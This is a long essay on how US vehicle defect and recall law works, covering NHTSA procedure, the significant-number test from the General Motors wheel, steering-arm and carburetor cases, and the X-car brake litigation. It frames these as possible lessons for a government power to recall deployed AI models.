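# What a recall power for deployed AI models could learn from vehicle defect law

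## How American law makes a carmaker recall a defective vehicle

A recall is a legal duty to tell the owners or users of a product about a defect and to remedy it. In the usual vehicle recall, the maker sends owners a letter and a dealer then makes the repair for free; the maker does not have to take the product back. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, oversees vehicle recalls under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Schwartz and Adler (1984), in *Product Recalls*, describe the Act as the first statute with a recall provision.

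The hard part of such a law is proving that a defect exists. The carmaker designed and tested the vehicle and holds the warranty claims. If it denies that anything is wrong, officials who know the vehicle far less well have to prove otherwise. NHTSA, the manufacturers and the courts have spent sixty years settling how much those officials have to prove. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. In June 2026, a US government order led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that customers were already using. The United States had no recall statute for AI comparable to the one for cars, so it had not settled what evidence the government needs to support such an order.

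An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes mainly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts using data. Its developers do not write rules that spell out its answers, so they cannot find a fault just by reading the code. A model is deployed once people outside the developer can use it. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so the developer can change it or switch it off for everyone at once. Anyone can download, copy and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot control the copies. A car falls between the two, because its maker usually cannot fix it without the owner's help but can identify the owner from state registration records.

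### From silent recalls to free repairs

Carmakers recalled vehicles long before any law required it. The earliest known case involved the 1903 Packard. In what Schwartz and Adler call the era of the "silent recall", a manufacturer told its dealers about a defect and how to repair it, and left them to inform the owners. Owners who had their cars serviced elsewhere often never heard about the defect. Between 1960 and 1966, manufacturers carried out 426 recalls covering more than 8.7 million cars, or 18.5% of the American cars built in those years. Neither of the main safety bills of 1966 dealt with recalls at first. Congress took up the issue only after committee hearings exposed the industry's failure to notify its customers.

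The 1966 Act required manufacturers to notify first purchasers of a safety defect, but not to repair it. Congress expected publicity to lead manufacturers to offer free repairs, and mostly it did. Manufacturers recalled 40 million vehicles between 1966 and 1973 and, by the NHTSA administrator's account, offered repairs for roughly nine in ten of them. But two manufacturers' refusals to pay for repairs damaged this voluntary arrangement. General Motors would not pay the $200 per car needed to fix defective heaters in more than 625,000 Corvairs, and only 7.6% of the owners brought their cars in. With NHTSA's permission, it had also denied in its notification letter that the Corvair was defective. Volkswagen declined to pay to fix a windshield-wiper fault in cars built from 1949 to 1969, and notified only 220,000 of 3.7 million owners because its records of first purchasers began in 1966.

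Congress amended the Act in 1974. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) on the signing said the new procedures provided recall and remedy "without any charge to the owner". Manufacturers now had to notify registered owners as well as first purchasers. The memo *Enforcement Litigation* lists two further changes, which mattered more to the balance of power between the agency and the industry. The maximum civil penalty for failing to notify doubled to $800,000, and NHTSA gained subpoena power, which let it compel companies to hand over evidence.

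Even when repairs were free, many owners did not bring their vehicles in. According to Schwartz and Adler, response rates averaged 75% before the amendments and about 50% for the recalls of 1975 to 1979. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 73.4% for vehicle recalls begun in 2024.

### Defects and broken standards

The U.S. Code's definition of a defect is close to circular, since the word "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. The definition of "motor vehicle safety" does more to determine which defects lead to a recall. The term means performance that "protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. A recall requires both a defect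 and a connection to safety, so peeling paint would not qualify, though it may well be a defect.

Congress did not define "unreasonable". Schwartz and Adler found little in the legislative history beyond a "commonsense" balancing of safety benefits against economic costs, and judged that the courts had applied the term liberally. Congress also did not specify how many failures make a defect, so the courts developed the significant-number test in litigation over General Motors wheels.

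A second ground for a recall is that a vehicle breaches a federal safety standard. The government sets each standard in advance as a minimum level of performance, so the dispute is narrower and concerns only whether the vehicle meets it. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and American regulators do not approve them before sale. Companies have occasionally resisted the duty to certify. In *Rex Chainbelt Inc v. A Volpe*, a company objected to certifying an entire vehicle when it had not installed all of the equipment.

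The government does not have to approve a car before it reaches the road, so it relies heavily on defect law to deal with unsafe cars afterwards. Of the 997 recalls in 2025, NHTSA classed 727 as defect recalls and 270 as recalls for breach of a standard. A defect case does not require a rule written beforehand, so it can cover a fault that no one foresaw, but the government has to argue each time about what counts as a defect. Defect recalls are the closer model for AI because there are few binding performance standards for AI to breach.

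### From a complaint to an order

Most of what NHTSA knows about a possible defect comes from failures, complaints and incidents in actual use. Owners can file a complaint online, by telephone or by mail. NHTSA posts every complaint on its website, and its technical staff review each one. For those that look serious, they assess how severe and how likely the hazard is and how many vehicles could have it. The law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA* also lists death and injury claims, warranty data, manufacturers' own field reports, foreign recalls and press coverage as sources.

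No fixed number of reports triggers an investigation, according to an older agency page, *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. The number can be small. NHTSA had received 10 reports when it told Nissan, in *Information Request ID PE23-020* (2024), that it was investigating crankshaft failures in 2016 to 2019 model-year Titan XD diesel trucks.

That letter opened a Preliminary Evaluation, the usual first stage of a formal investigation. In this stage the agency asks the manufacturer for information, and complete answers begin to narrow the gap between what the two know. If the concern remains, NHTSA moves to an Engineering Analysis, its most intensive stage. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* sets a target of eight months for a Preliminary Evaluation and 18 months for an Engineering Analysis. The agency has not reliably met its targets.

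When an investigation finds a defect, NHTSA normally sends the manufacturer a recall request letter that sets out its view and asks for a recall of the vehicles. DORI Saves Lives' *Investigations*, a consumer guide, treats this notice as the close of the investigation. The letter is not an order, and the manufacturer may refuse.

The formal procedure begins after a manufacturer refuses to recall a vehicle. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the Secretary of Transportation, who delegates these powers to NHTSA, must notify the manufacturer immediately after making an initial decision that a safety defect exists. The agency must also disclose the information behind the decision and publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Before the agency makes a final decision, the manufacturer must have a chance to argue that there is no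 defect or that the defect does not affect safety. Other interested people can also take part, in writing or at a public meeting. Under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, the NHTSA administrator then bases the final decision on the investigative file and what people submitted at the meeting.

If the final decision goes against the manufacturer, NHTSA must order it to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to remedy the defect, generally by repair, replacement or refund.

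### What the government has to prove in court

The manufacturer can contest a final order in a federal district court, and under the U.S. Code's *Actions by the Attorney General* the government can sue there to enforce it. Both may happen at once. In January 1974, NHTSA ordered General Motors to notify owners of 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs about a steering part. The company sued in Michigan the next day to have the order set aside, and the government sued in Washington a month later.

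The trial is the most demanding part of the system. It is *de novo*, so the judge hears the evidence afresh and reaches an independent conclusion. NHTSA's finding does not bind the court, even if it took years of engineering work. Judge Leventhal set out the rule in the Cadillac case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), drawing on an earlier decision of the same court. The government must prove both that a defect exists and that it involves an unreasonable risk of accidents.

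In a 1973 report, the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a weaker form of judicial review, in which manufacturers would appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit. That court would have had to uphold the agency's factual findings if "substantial evidence" supported them, even if the judges would have weighed the evidence differently. Disputes over the facts would then have been settled mainly at the agency's own hearing. The final law left these disputes to the district courts instead, so NHTSA has to build a disputed case from the start knowing that it may have to prove it to a judge.

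The burden shifts during the trial, however, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a case about brakes. The government first makes a *prima facie* case, one strong enough to succeed if nobody answers it, by proving that the defect caused a significant number of failures. The court then presumes that the whole class of vehicles is defective, and the manufacturer has to rebut that presumption. The manufacturer can also argue that owners caused the failures through abuse or neglect that it could not have foreseen, but it carries the burden on that defense from the start.

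Leventhal justified putting part of the burden on the company by noting that carmakers can learn from their dealers what goes wrong and have a commercial motive to find out. He thought it fair that a manufacturer relying on a good safety record should compile the data. This reasoning comes from his partial dissent and is not the court's holding, but it addresses the difficulty of proving a defect in court when the other side has most of the evidence. It seems to apply at least as strongly to the developer of a hosted model, whose servers handle every request.

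Litigation is slow. The government filed the brake case in 1983, and the court ruled in April 1987. A manufacturer need not repair anything while a case is pending, as the National Association of Attorneys General pointed out in a 2021 overview. The U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce* gives owners some protection by letting NHTSA order a provisional notice once an enforcement suit has begun. The notice describes the alleged defect and the precautions the agency thinks necessary. It also tells owners that the manufacturer disputes the finding and that free repair depends on the outcome of the suit.

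A manufacturer that fails to notify owners owes a civil penalty unless it wins the case or persuades the court to suspend the order. To get a suspension, it must show both that its refusal is reasonable and that it is likely to win.

### Why carmakers seldom wait for an order

Nearly all recalls happen without any of this. The statute also places a duty on the manufacturer. A company that learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it relates to safety must notify NHTSA and the owners, and then provide the remedy. The weakness in this wording is that the duty depends on the company's own decision. When NHTSA believes that a manufacturer should have acted sooner, the dispute is over what its engineers knew and when.

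Of the 997 recalls in 2025, manufacturers began 874, or 88%, without NHTSA's involvement. The other 123 were influenced recalls, which a manufacturer starts after a NHTSA investigation but without an order. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* confirms that the agency ordered none of the 2025 recalls. The order in the title came in April 2026 and concerned replacement air bag inflators. The analysis adds that even after NHTSA has made an initial decision, the result has usually been a voluntary recall or some other settlement.

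Even a "voluntary" recall may be made under pressure. A company that recalls early avoids possible penalties and the cost of fighting the agency, and Schwartz and Adler cite bad publicity and product liability claims as further reasons. Counting recalls also understates NHTSA's part. The 123 influenced recalls of 2025 covered 15.8 million vehicles and items of equipment, slightly more than the 15.5 million in the other 874, so an influenced recall was on average about seven times as large. The number of influenced recalls also varies widely: there were 288 in 2008, 33 in 2022 and 47 in 2024. It seems likely that manufacturers deal with many small and clear faults on their own, and that the agency's effort goes disproportionately into large populations of vehicles, where a recall costs the most and a company has the most reason to resist.

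Because so few disputes reach a judge, there is little case law. By 1984, Schwartz and Adler could cite only "a handful of cases" interpreting the defect provision, and the leading ones all involved General Motors.

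## General Motors wheels and steering arms: what counts as a safety defect

Three of those General Motors (GM) cases reached the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, between 1975 and 1977. They concerned truck wheels that broke apart, steering arms that snapped, and carburetors that leaked fuel and caused engine fires. GM did not dispute that the parts had failed, but in the first case it argued that the failures did not amount to a defect. In the other two, it conceded the defect but argued that the remaining risk was too small to be a safety issue.

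### Broken wheels on overloaded trucks

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*, was the first appeal about the defect provisions of the 1966 Act. GM had offered a three-piece Kelsey-Hayes wheel as an option on its three-quarter-ton Chevrolet and GMC pickups of model years 1960 to 1965. Buyers liked it because they could change the tire in the field. About 200,000 trucks had the option, for a total of 810,000 wheels. Owners fitted campers or other special bodies to roughly 50,000 of those trucks. When a wheel broke, the tire lost its air at once and could come off, and the driver could lose control.

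In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told NHTSA, then called the National Highway Safety Bureau, about an injury caused by a wheel failure. GM found 53 failures in its records and blamed overloading. But the agency's engineers calculated that 96% of the known failures had happened under loads below the wheel's design strength, and their tests of the metal pointed to a manufacturing fault.

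Even so, the agency settled in October 1969. GM agreed to replace the wheels for free on trucks with campers or special bodies, while owners of plain trucks got only a letter about loading and tire pressure. Nader sued the agency over the deal, and a judge told it to finish investigating the plain trucks, where the agency found 98 failures. In November 1970 it ordered GM to notify all owners who still had the wheels, and GM refused.

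By the time the case was ready for a ruling, the number of failure reports GM had received had grown to 2,361, according to Judge Oliver Gasch of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. GM had verified only 153 failures. Its investigators would verify a failure only if they could see the broken wheel, which many owners had not kept. The government therefore filed 160 sworn statements describing 436 failures. A statistician estimated from a random sample that, if asked, 707 of the owners who had reported failures would have sworn to a total of 1,503 failures. GM's statistician replied that owners might misremember, but GM offered no evidence that any particular statement was wrong.

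In June 1974 Gasch ruled for the government without a trial. He held that a large number of failures proved a defect "regardless of the cause", so GM's only defense was to show that the failures had not happened. Judith Miller reported in *That GM Wheel*, a December 1974 magazine article, that GM scorned this as the "numbers" theory. The company thought the government should have to prove that the wheel had an engineering fault and that the failures had injured or killed a number of people. By Miller's account the wheel had caused many accidents and several injuries, but no deaths.

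### How many failures are significant

The appeals court rejected both Gasch's rule and GM's alternative. Judge Leventhal, writing for the court, held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes the use the maker specifies and improper use the maker should have expected, which the opinion calls "ordinary abuse". Failures from age and wear do not count.

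A footnote explains "significant". The number has to be more than trivial, and whether it is depends on the facts of the case. The D.C. Circuit listed three things to consider:

- the failure rate of the part;
- the failure rates of comparable parts;
- the importance of the part to the safe operation of the vehicle.

The court set no percentage and added that the failures normally will not be a substantial share of the parts produced. A fixed percentage would be hard to reconcile with the third factor, since a failure rate that is tolerable in a door handle may be intolerable in a wheel. The rate can be low. The estimated 1,503 wheel failures were about 0.19% of the 810,000 wheels. The true rate was probably higher, because the estimate covered only owners who had already reported a failure.

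*Wheels* gives less guidance on applying the factors than the list suggests. GM had said in its court papers that it "has never denied that a significant number of wheels failed", so the judges did not have to decide how many failures were enough to be significant. They also did not compare the wheel with others, although there was evidence for doing so. Gasch had noted that GM fitted 311,000 wheels of a similar design, made from hot-rolled rather than cold-rolled metal, and that owners had reported few if any rim failures on them. He thought this might indicate a manufacturing fault but did not base his decision on it.

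### Why the government need not explain the failure

The government did not have to show what was wrong with the metal, because the Act covers defects in performance. The Senate's bill had covered defects in "design, construction, components or materials", and the Senate committee understood a defect as a mistake in design, manufacture or assembly. The House bill added "performance", and Congress kept the word in the final Act. The appeals court concluded that a part's performance record could prove a defect by itself, so no judge had to settle the argument about metallurgy that the agency and GM had been having since 1969.

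The government must still rule out age and wear as the cause of the failures. Parts such as tires, lights and brake linings are supposed to wear out, and the court thought it would make no economic sense to demand that they never fail. For a part meant to last as long as the vehicle, such as a wheel, proof of a significant number of failures is enough. For a part that owners are expected to replace, the government must show that a significant number failed before the normal replacement age or mileage. Some of the truck wheels had broken very early, one after about 2,000 miles.

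The appeals court thought Gasch was wrong to treat misuse by owners as equally irrelevant. His rule would have made GM responsible for a wheel that collapsed under four times its specified load. The court found that incompatible with the "commonsense" balance between safety and cost that Congress had meant by an "unreasonable" risk. It also relied on a 1974 report in which a House committee said manufacturers need not correct a problem if they can establish that abuse or poor maintenance caused it.

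### Who has to prove misuse

GM wanted to count only failures on trucks that owners had used within its specifications. The court thought this ignored how people drive. GM's own lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion," and a GM vice-president had said that the wheel was designed to take a "reasonable overload" of 15%. If a maker knows that owners will exceed a limit, the part needs some margin of safety beyond it.

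Proof was the harder problem, because nobody could reconstruct the loading history of every truck. Gasch had feared that any defense based on misuse would force the government to show that each owner was blameless. The court responded by shifting the burden of proof, an approach the 1987 brake ruling later applied. Once the government has ruled out age and wear, the court presumes that the failures happened in specified use or under foreseeable misuse. The maker then has to prove gross abuse or neglect, so doubt about how owners loaded their trucks counts against it.

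Whether misuse is foreseeable depends on how people use the vehicle, experience with comparable vehicles, and what the maker has told its customers. The court gave loading these trucks with 12,000 pounds as an example of gross abuse, even though a handful of owners might try it. The trucks' proper maximum weight, including the load, was 5,500 to 6,700 pounds, depending on the tires.

GM's information to customers weakened its case. A plate fixed to each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds and referred owners to a chart in the manual, but the chart had no entry for these wheels. An owner who multiplied the 1,800-pound capacity given for one type of tire by four would have got 7,200 pounds, when the correct figure was 6,000. More than 40 of the 160 owners who gave statements believed the limit was 7,500. GM argued that it could not have predicted how many large campers people would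 buy in the mid-1960s, but its 1965 brochure showed one of these pickups carrying a camper and towing a motorboat. A company will struggle to call a use unforeseeable if it advertised that use, which may matter when an AI developer blames its users for a model's dangerous answers.

The maker can also use evidence about misuse to narrow a recall. The court pointed out that police cars get much rougher treatment than family cars, so a part might be defective in one and not in the other. If GM could show that failures occurred only in a distinct kind of use, it could limit the finding to vehicles used that way.

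GM argued that its two letters of 1969 had already told owners what they needed to know. The court decided that the letters did not discharge GM's duty, because they warned about dangerous loading and never acknowledged a fault in the wheel. The second letter offered free replacements only for trucks with campers or special bodies, which could easily have led other owners to think their wheels were safe.

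### What happened to the wheels

The government had a strong case under the new test, but it did not win the appeal. Some of its own sworn statements described very heavy loads, including a truck that weighed 9,700 pounds in all, and these entitled GM to a trial on gross abuse. To avoid a trial, the government needed undisputed evidence that a significant number of wheels had failed in specified use or under foreseeable misuse, even excluding the extreme cases. It lacked that evidence because its lawyers had believed that cause was irrelevant and had not asked owners for their loading histories when they collected the statements.

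The appeals court sent the case back and said that the government might well win at trial. GM settled without a trial and recalled the wheels, as NHTSA reported in *Enforcement Litigation*. NHTSA (1975) still listed the case as in litigation on August 31 of that year. *Wheels:3 piece*, an entry copied from the agency's recall data, records a GM recall of 123,170 vehicles on November 25. The entry does not name the trucks, but the part, maker and date fit. Earlier that month, the D.C. Circuit had also set aside a $100,000 penalty that Gasch had imposed on GM and sent that question back.

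So the case that defined foreseeable misuse ended without a ruling on whether these owners' misuse was foreseeable. By then, more than seven years had passed since Nader's letter, and ten since GM stopped offering the wheel.

### Steering arms and the evidence of spare parts

The court in *Wheels* did not have to decide when a defect relates to safety, the second half of the definition, because nobody disputed that a wheel breaking apart on the road is dangerous. That question came up in 1977 in *Pitman Arm*, the case about 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. A pitman arm carries the steering wheel's movement to the linkage that turns the front wheels. If it breaks, the driver can no longer steer.

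Sales of spare parts were the main proof of a defect. GM had sold 26,424 replacement pitman arms for the 1959 and 1960 models, against 4,519 for the two model years before and 4,423 for the two after. Garages may replace a part for reasons other than failure, but those reasons should apply about equally to neighboring model years. A sixfold difference therefore needs another explanation, and GM offered no serious one. Tests by both sides also showed that the arm could break from metal fatigue after many parking and turning maneuvers. The trial judge, again Gasch, found a defect without a trial on that issue, and GM did not challenge the finding on appeal.

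GM instead disputed that the defect was a safety risk. Its engineers had measured a load of 2,237 pounds on the steering arm during normal parking, but only 212 pounds during a slow lane change at 70 miles per hour. The company's experts reasoned that an arm with a growing crack would therefore break during parking, before the crack was large enough for the arm to break at speed.

The government's metallurgist disagreed. He thought a heavy load could weaken an arm without breaking it, so that it broke later under a lighter one. The government also called Karen Arbuckle of Des Moines, whose 1960 Cadillac had lost its steering during a right turn at 10 to 15 miles per hour. The car crossed the empty oncoming lane and hit the opposite curb.

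GM also presented what it called a risk analysis. Alan Tetelman, an expert on fractures, multiplied the number of arms likely to break by the average harm from each break. He expected about 250 more failures in the cars still on the road. From these he predicted one incapacitating injury, one lesser injury and a less than 1% chance of a death. The cars had already done about 96% of the driving they would ever do, with no documented injury or death. Gasch was persuaded and ruled for GM.

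The D.C. Circuit reversed the district judge in a very short unsigned opinion. The majority relied on three facts that nobody had contradicted: GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these models as for adjacent years, arms had broken while people were driving, and a driver whose arm breaks loses control of the car. The court held that these facts showed an unreasonable risk of accidents, and the majority thought the government should have won without a trial. The opinion does not mention Tetelman's forecast.

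### Leventhal's objection

Leventhal agreed that GM's victory should be overturned, but he would have ordered a new trial. He thought proof of a systematic defect in a vital part creates a strong presumption that the defect relates to safety, but that the maker should have a chance to rebut that presumption. He wrote that the majority had turned a "strong suspicion of dangerousness" into a conclusive presumption.

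He distinguished systematic defects from the occasional bad car that any factory turns out. Buyers accept some risk of getting a bad car, because eliminating that risk would make cars prohibitively expensive. A systematic defect shows up in an unusually high failure rate across a class of cars, or in tests showing that failure is likely in conditions drivers normally encounter.

On his account, a maker could rebut the presumption with laboratory tests showing that the part fails only when failure is harmless, or with experience on the road, if it had enough data to support a prediction. GM's forecast fell well short of the second standard. Tetelman had estimated the chance of an accident from a GM file of 158 reported events. GM engineers had confirmed about 64 of these as broken pitman arms, and two of the 64 involved accidents, a rate of about 3%. The unconfirmed events included about 19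 more accidents, and counting every event in the file would have raised the rate to about 13%. The 64 failures were also a tiny sample, since sales of spare parts suggested there had been thousands, and GM had not tried to show that the 64 were typical.

He was not persuaded by the lack of recorded injuries either. No one had collected the records, so the consequences of most of the failures were unknown. If the case had come up when the cars were new, he would not have asked for injuries at all, because the defect alone would have justified an order "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed".

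He also thought Gasch had been wrong to treat the experts' disagreement as a draw and rule against the government for that reason. A judge in a safety case has to decide which side has the better argument, and here one incident could help. GM's theory implied that steering arms would hardly ever break under light loads, but by the company's own measurements, Arbuckle's steering arm had broken under a light load.

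The disagreement between Leventhal and the majority had little effect on the Cadillacs, most of which were already off the road. It matters more for a product whose failures look alarming but may be harmless in practice. The majority's approach is quicker and needs less data, but leads to some unnecessary recalls. Leventhal's would avoid some of those recalls while giving manufacturers a reason to keep litigating.

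### Engine fires and common sense

The D.C. Circuit decided the third case, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, known as *Quadrajet*, later in 1977. It concerned the carburetors in 1965 Chevrolets and in 1966 Chevrolets and Buicks. A metal plug sealed a hole in each carburetor, and some were badly fitted. If a plug came loose, gasoline could spill into the engine compartment and catch fire. GM acknowledged reports of at least 665 fires, and the government put the number at 958 or more.

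GM conceded the defect and again offered forecasts. One of its managers predicted between less than one and three future injuries. An engineer said that heat had gradually loosened the plugs and that they had already moved almost as far as they would, so future failures would be "negligible". The court assumed that both forecasts were accurate and still ruled for the government without a trial.

In *Quadrajet*, the court began with the word "commonsense" from *Wheels*. In *Wheels* the word had limited the government's case, because common sense does not require parts that never wear out, but here it counted against GM. An engine fire may surprise the driver, spread quickly to the passengers or break out where stopping is dangerous, and the court thought this was obviously an unreasonable risk. It held that when a defect is admitted and its consequences are this serious, even an "exceedingly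 small" number of injuries is unreasonably large.

This is consistent with the significant-number test, which uses the number of past failures to determine whether there is a defect. The number of future injuries bears on whether the defect relates to safety, and a defect that creates a hazard like fire can do so even if almost no injuries are expected.

The court gave two reasons for not waiting. The Act is meant to prevent serious injuries, and past luck does not protect future drivers. A rule that excused old defects would also reward delay, since a company could fight an order until most of the cars had been scrapped and then point to how few were left. GM had already predicted 43 carburetor failures for 1970 and 1971, and NHTSA, relying largely on the company's information, had decided not to order a notification. GM later reported 167 failures for those years. The court also held that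 the risk should be judged as of 1974, when NHTSA issued its order, whereas GM's experts had looked only at the years after 1976.

GM replied that common sense includes considering cost. The objection was fair, and the court's answer depended partly on the facts of the case. The carburetors had not met GM's own assembly standards, and the order required GM only to notify owners. Since the 1974 amendments, a recall normally means paying for the repair as well, so cost is now a stronger objection. Leventhal had suggested a better answer in a footnote to *Pitman Arm*. As cars leave the road, the total risk falls, but so does the total cost of repairs. Age alone therefore does not make a repair poor value, although the expense of tracing the remaining owners may matter more.

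The trial court had imposed the maximum penalty of $400,000 without hearing argument on the amount. The appeals court sided with GM on this one point and sent the question back, because the law had been unsettled and GM's decision to fight might have been reasonable.

### The agency's shortcut

NHTSA had deliberately pursued these results. In *Enforcement Litigation* it called its approach a *per se* theory, using the antitrust term for conduct that is illegal in itself. Under this theory, a defect relates to safety if it causes a critical part to fail, starts a fire or suddenly moves the driver away from the controls, even without accident figures.

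The agency's reasons were practical. Police officers are not trained to spot defects, and after a bad crash investigators often cannot tell whether a part broke before the impact or because of it. Owners repair their cars and throw away the evidence. Proving the accidents in court is even harder. In a case about Ford seats, a judge had suggested that the government bring in every owner who had reported an accident, along with their mechanics and doctors.

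NHTSA read *Pitman Arm* and *Quadrajet* as endorsing its theory. That is largely right, though *Quadrajet* is worded a little more narrowly. The court there relied on an established defect, a hazard as dangerous as a sudden fire, and the fact that no one disputed that at least some more fires would occur. A manufacturer that could show no further failures would happen might still have a defense.

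### The test in steps

Together the three cases give a two-part test. It works best when each failure leaves a broken part behind, as later became clear in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), which was built on circumstantial evidence. A decision-maker could apply the test as follows.

**Is there a defect?**

1. Identify the part, the vehicles that have it and what counts as a failure.
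2. Count the failures in actual use. Owners' reports, sworn statements, sampling and sales of spare parts can all contribute, and the engineering cause can remain unknown.
3. Leave out failures from age and wear. For a part that owners routinely replace, count only those that came before the normal replacement age or mileage.
4. Decide whether the remaining number is significant, using the failure rate, the record of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. Do not look for a set percentage.
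5. If it is, presume that the failures happened in normal operation, and let the maker try to prove unforeseeable abuse or neglect. The defect stands if a significant number of failures is left after removing those that the maker has explained.

**Does the defect relate to safety?**

6. Ask what happens to the people in and around the vehicle when the part fails. Loss of steering or a fire is enough, even if no one has yet been hurt.
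7. Ask whether at least some failures are still to come, judging from the date of the agency's order. If so, a forecast of few injuries does not excuse the maker. Leventhal would add a further step here for a vital part, and let the maker prove that its failures are not dangerous in practice.

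## General Motors X-car brakes: a case the government lost

The significant-number test begins with a count of failures, but a skid is harder to classify as a failure than a broken wheel, because any car will skid if the driver brakes too hard for the road. The government sued GM in August 1983 over skids in its 1980 X-cars, but lost at trial in 1987 and on appeal in 1988.

The X-cars were small front-wheel-drive cars that GM sold as the Chevrolet Citation, Buick Skylark, Oldsmobile Omega and Pontiac Phoenix. GM sold about 1.1 million of the 1980 models. According to the government, the rear wheels tended to lock, or stop turning, too early in braking, which made the cars spin. TIME's *Safety Brake* (1983) reported that the government blamed the brakes for 71 injuries and 15 deaths, and that repairing every car could cost an estimated $170 million. NHTSA had received more than 2,000 complaints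 when the suit began and over 4,000 by February 1985.

The government wanted a recall of every 1980 X-car and about $4 million in penalties. It also accused GM of giving investigators false information. The Christian Science Monitor's *US accuses GM of lying about X-car brake defect* (1983) called the charge the first attempt to penalize a carmaker for giving false information in a defect investigation. The court left that charge for a separate trial, which had not taken place by the time of the appeal.

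### Why cars skid

When a brake holds a wheel harder than the tire can grip the road, the wheel locks and the tire slides. If the front wheels lock first, the car usually slides straight ahead, but the driver cannot steer. If the rear wheels lock first, the car stops sooner but is more likely to spin. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an X-car traveling at 30 miles per hour on a slippery road needed 84 feet to stop with its front wheels locked and 67 feet with its rear wheels locked.

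No brake design of the time could make all four wheels lock together in every stop, because the ideal balance between front and rear changes with the load, the road and the force of braking. NHTSA's standard emphasized stopping distance and did not specify which wheels should lock first. Manufacturers had designed many cars on American roads to lock their rear wheels first. The government therefore accepted that rear-wheel lockup was not a defect in itself, but argued that the X-cars' rear wheels locked prematurely, before a driver would expect it.

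### Two partial recalls

NHTSA opened an Engineering Analysis in November 1979, after ten complaints. *Department Of Transportation's Investigation Of Rear Brake Lockup Problems In 1980 X-Body* (1983), a review by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found that NHTSA did little in the next 13 months except send GM one letter asking for information. NHTSA did not press GM to act until July 1981. GM denied any defect but agreed to recall 47,371 cars with manual transmissions, to avoid "prolonged and costly litigation". Its dealers replaced a valve that limits the pressure on the rear brakes.

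NHTSA's engineers began skid tests on a Buick Skylark the day GM agreed to the recall. With the original valve and the high-friction rear linings that GM had fitted to cars with manual transmissions, the rear wheels locked first in 16 of 20 runs. With the new valve and milder linings, they never locked first in 24 runs. The tests pointed to the linings more than the valve, but GM's recall left the linings in place. NHTSA told GM about the results but kept the tests out of its public file until January 1983.

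That month NHTSA made an initial decision that the cars with high-friction linings were defective, and within four weeks GM agreed to recall about 240,000 cars. NHTSA then obtained internal documents showing that GM's test drivers had reported lockups before the cars went on sale. It dropped its administrative procedure and went straight to court over all 1.1 million cars. The D.C. Circuit noted that in every earlier reported recall case, NHTSA had completed that procedure first.

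The trial began in March 1984 before Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, without a jury. The court had allotted six weeks, but the trial took 113 days spread over more than a year, with 33 witnesses and nearly 3,700 exhibits.

### What drivers could prove

The government relied mainly on drivers' accounts. Twelve drivers testified in court, all with at least 20 years' experience, and each described more than one skid after moderate or moderately hard braking. Another 41 gave sworn testimony out of court. Howell Brewer, head of NHTSA's vehicle dynamics group, read statements from 109 other owners and judged three-quarters of them "consistent with" rear-wheel lockup. From these results, a statistician projected that about 1,400 of the complaints fit the same description.

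Jackson assumed that the drivers were telling the truth and that the other owners would have testified similarly, but he held that their accounts were not competent evidence of a brake fault. A driver cannot tell how a car divides its braking force between front and rear. Worn tires, a sloping road or a change in the surface can cause the same spin. He compared evidence "consistent with" a fault to a medical symptom that fits many illnesses. The D.C. Circuit later pointed out that 82.5% of the reported skids had happened on wet, snowy or icy roads.

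A statistician in *Wheels* had also projected from a sample, but those reports described broken wheels. In the X-car case, it was unclear what each report meant, so collecting more reports would not have resolved the doubt.

### How a film changed the complaint count

The government also argued that an unusual number of complaints about one model suggested the car was at fault, even if no single driver could diagnose the problem. In mid-1981 a search of NHTSA's computer had found 54 complaints about 1980 X-cars and none about any other front-wheel-drive car.

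NHTSA publicized its initial decision with a film of an X-car spinning, which an estimated 53 million people saw on television. *General Motors X-Car Brake Lock-up*, by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that had petitioned for a wider recall, reports that NHTSA received 364 complaints in the three years before the decision, including one report of a death. In the next five weeks NHTSA received 900 more, including 13 reports of deaths. In the sample of complaints that NHTSA classed as consistent with lockup, 91% mentioned the publicity.

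Publicity can raise a complaint count without any new failures. An owner who had skidded a year earlier and blamed the ice now had another explanation and knew where to report it, while owners of other models had no such prompt. Some of the new complaints may have described real faults that had gone unreported, but NHTSA could no longer compare the total fairly with the totals for other cars. This is awkward for NHTSA because it normally announces an investigation partly to find more affected owners. It would be safer to compare complaint rates from before the announcement.

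The D.C. Circuit thought the number of complaints before the film was unremarkable. GM and NHTSA had received 124 skidding complaints about the 611,651 X-cars with the brake parts that remained in use after both recalls, a slightly lower rate than for older Dodge Darts and Plymouth Valiants, which NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect. Jackson, however, described the X-car's complaint rate before the publicity as unusually high, and wrote that the true reasons might never be known.

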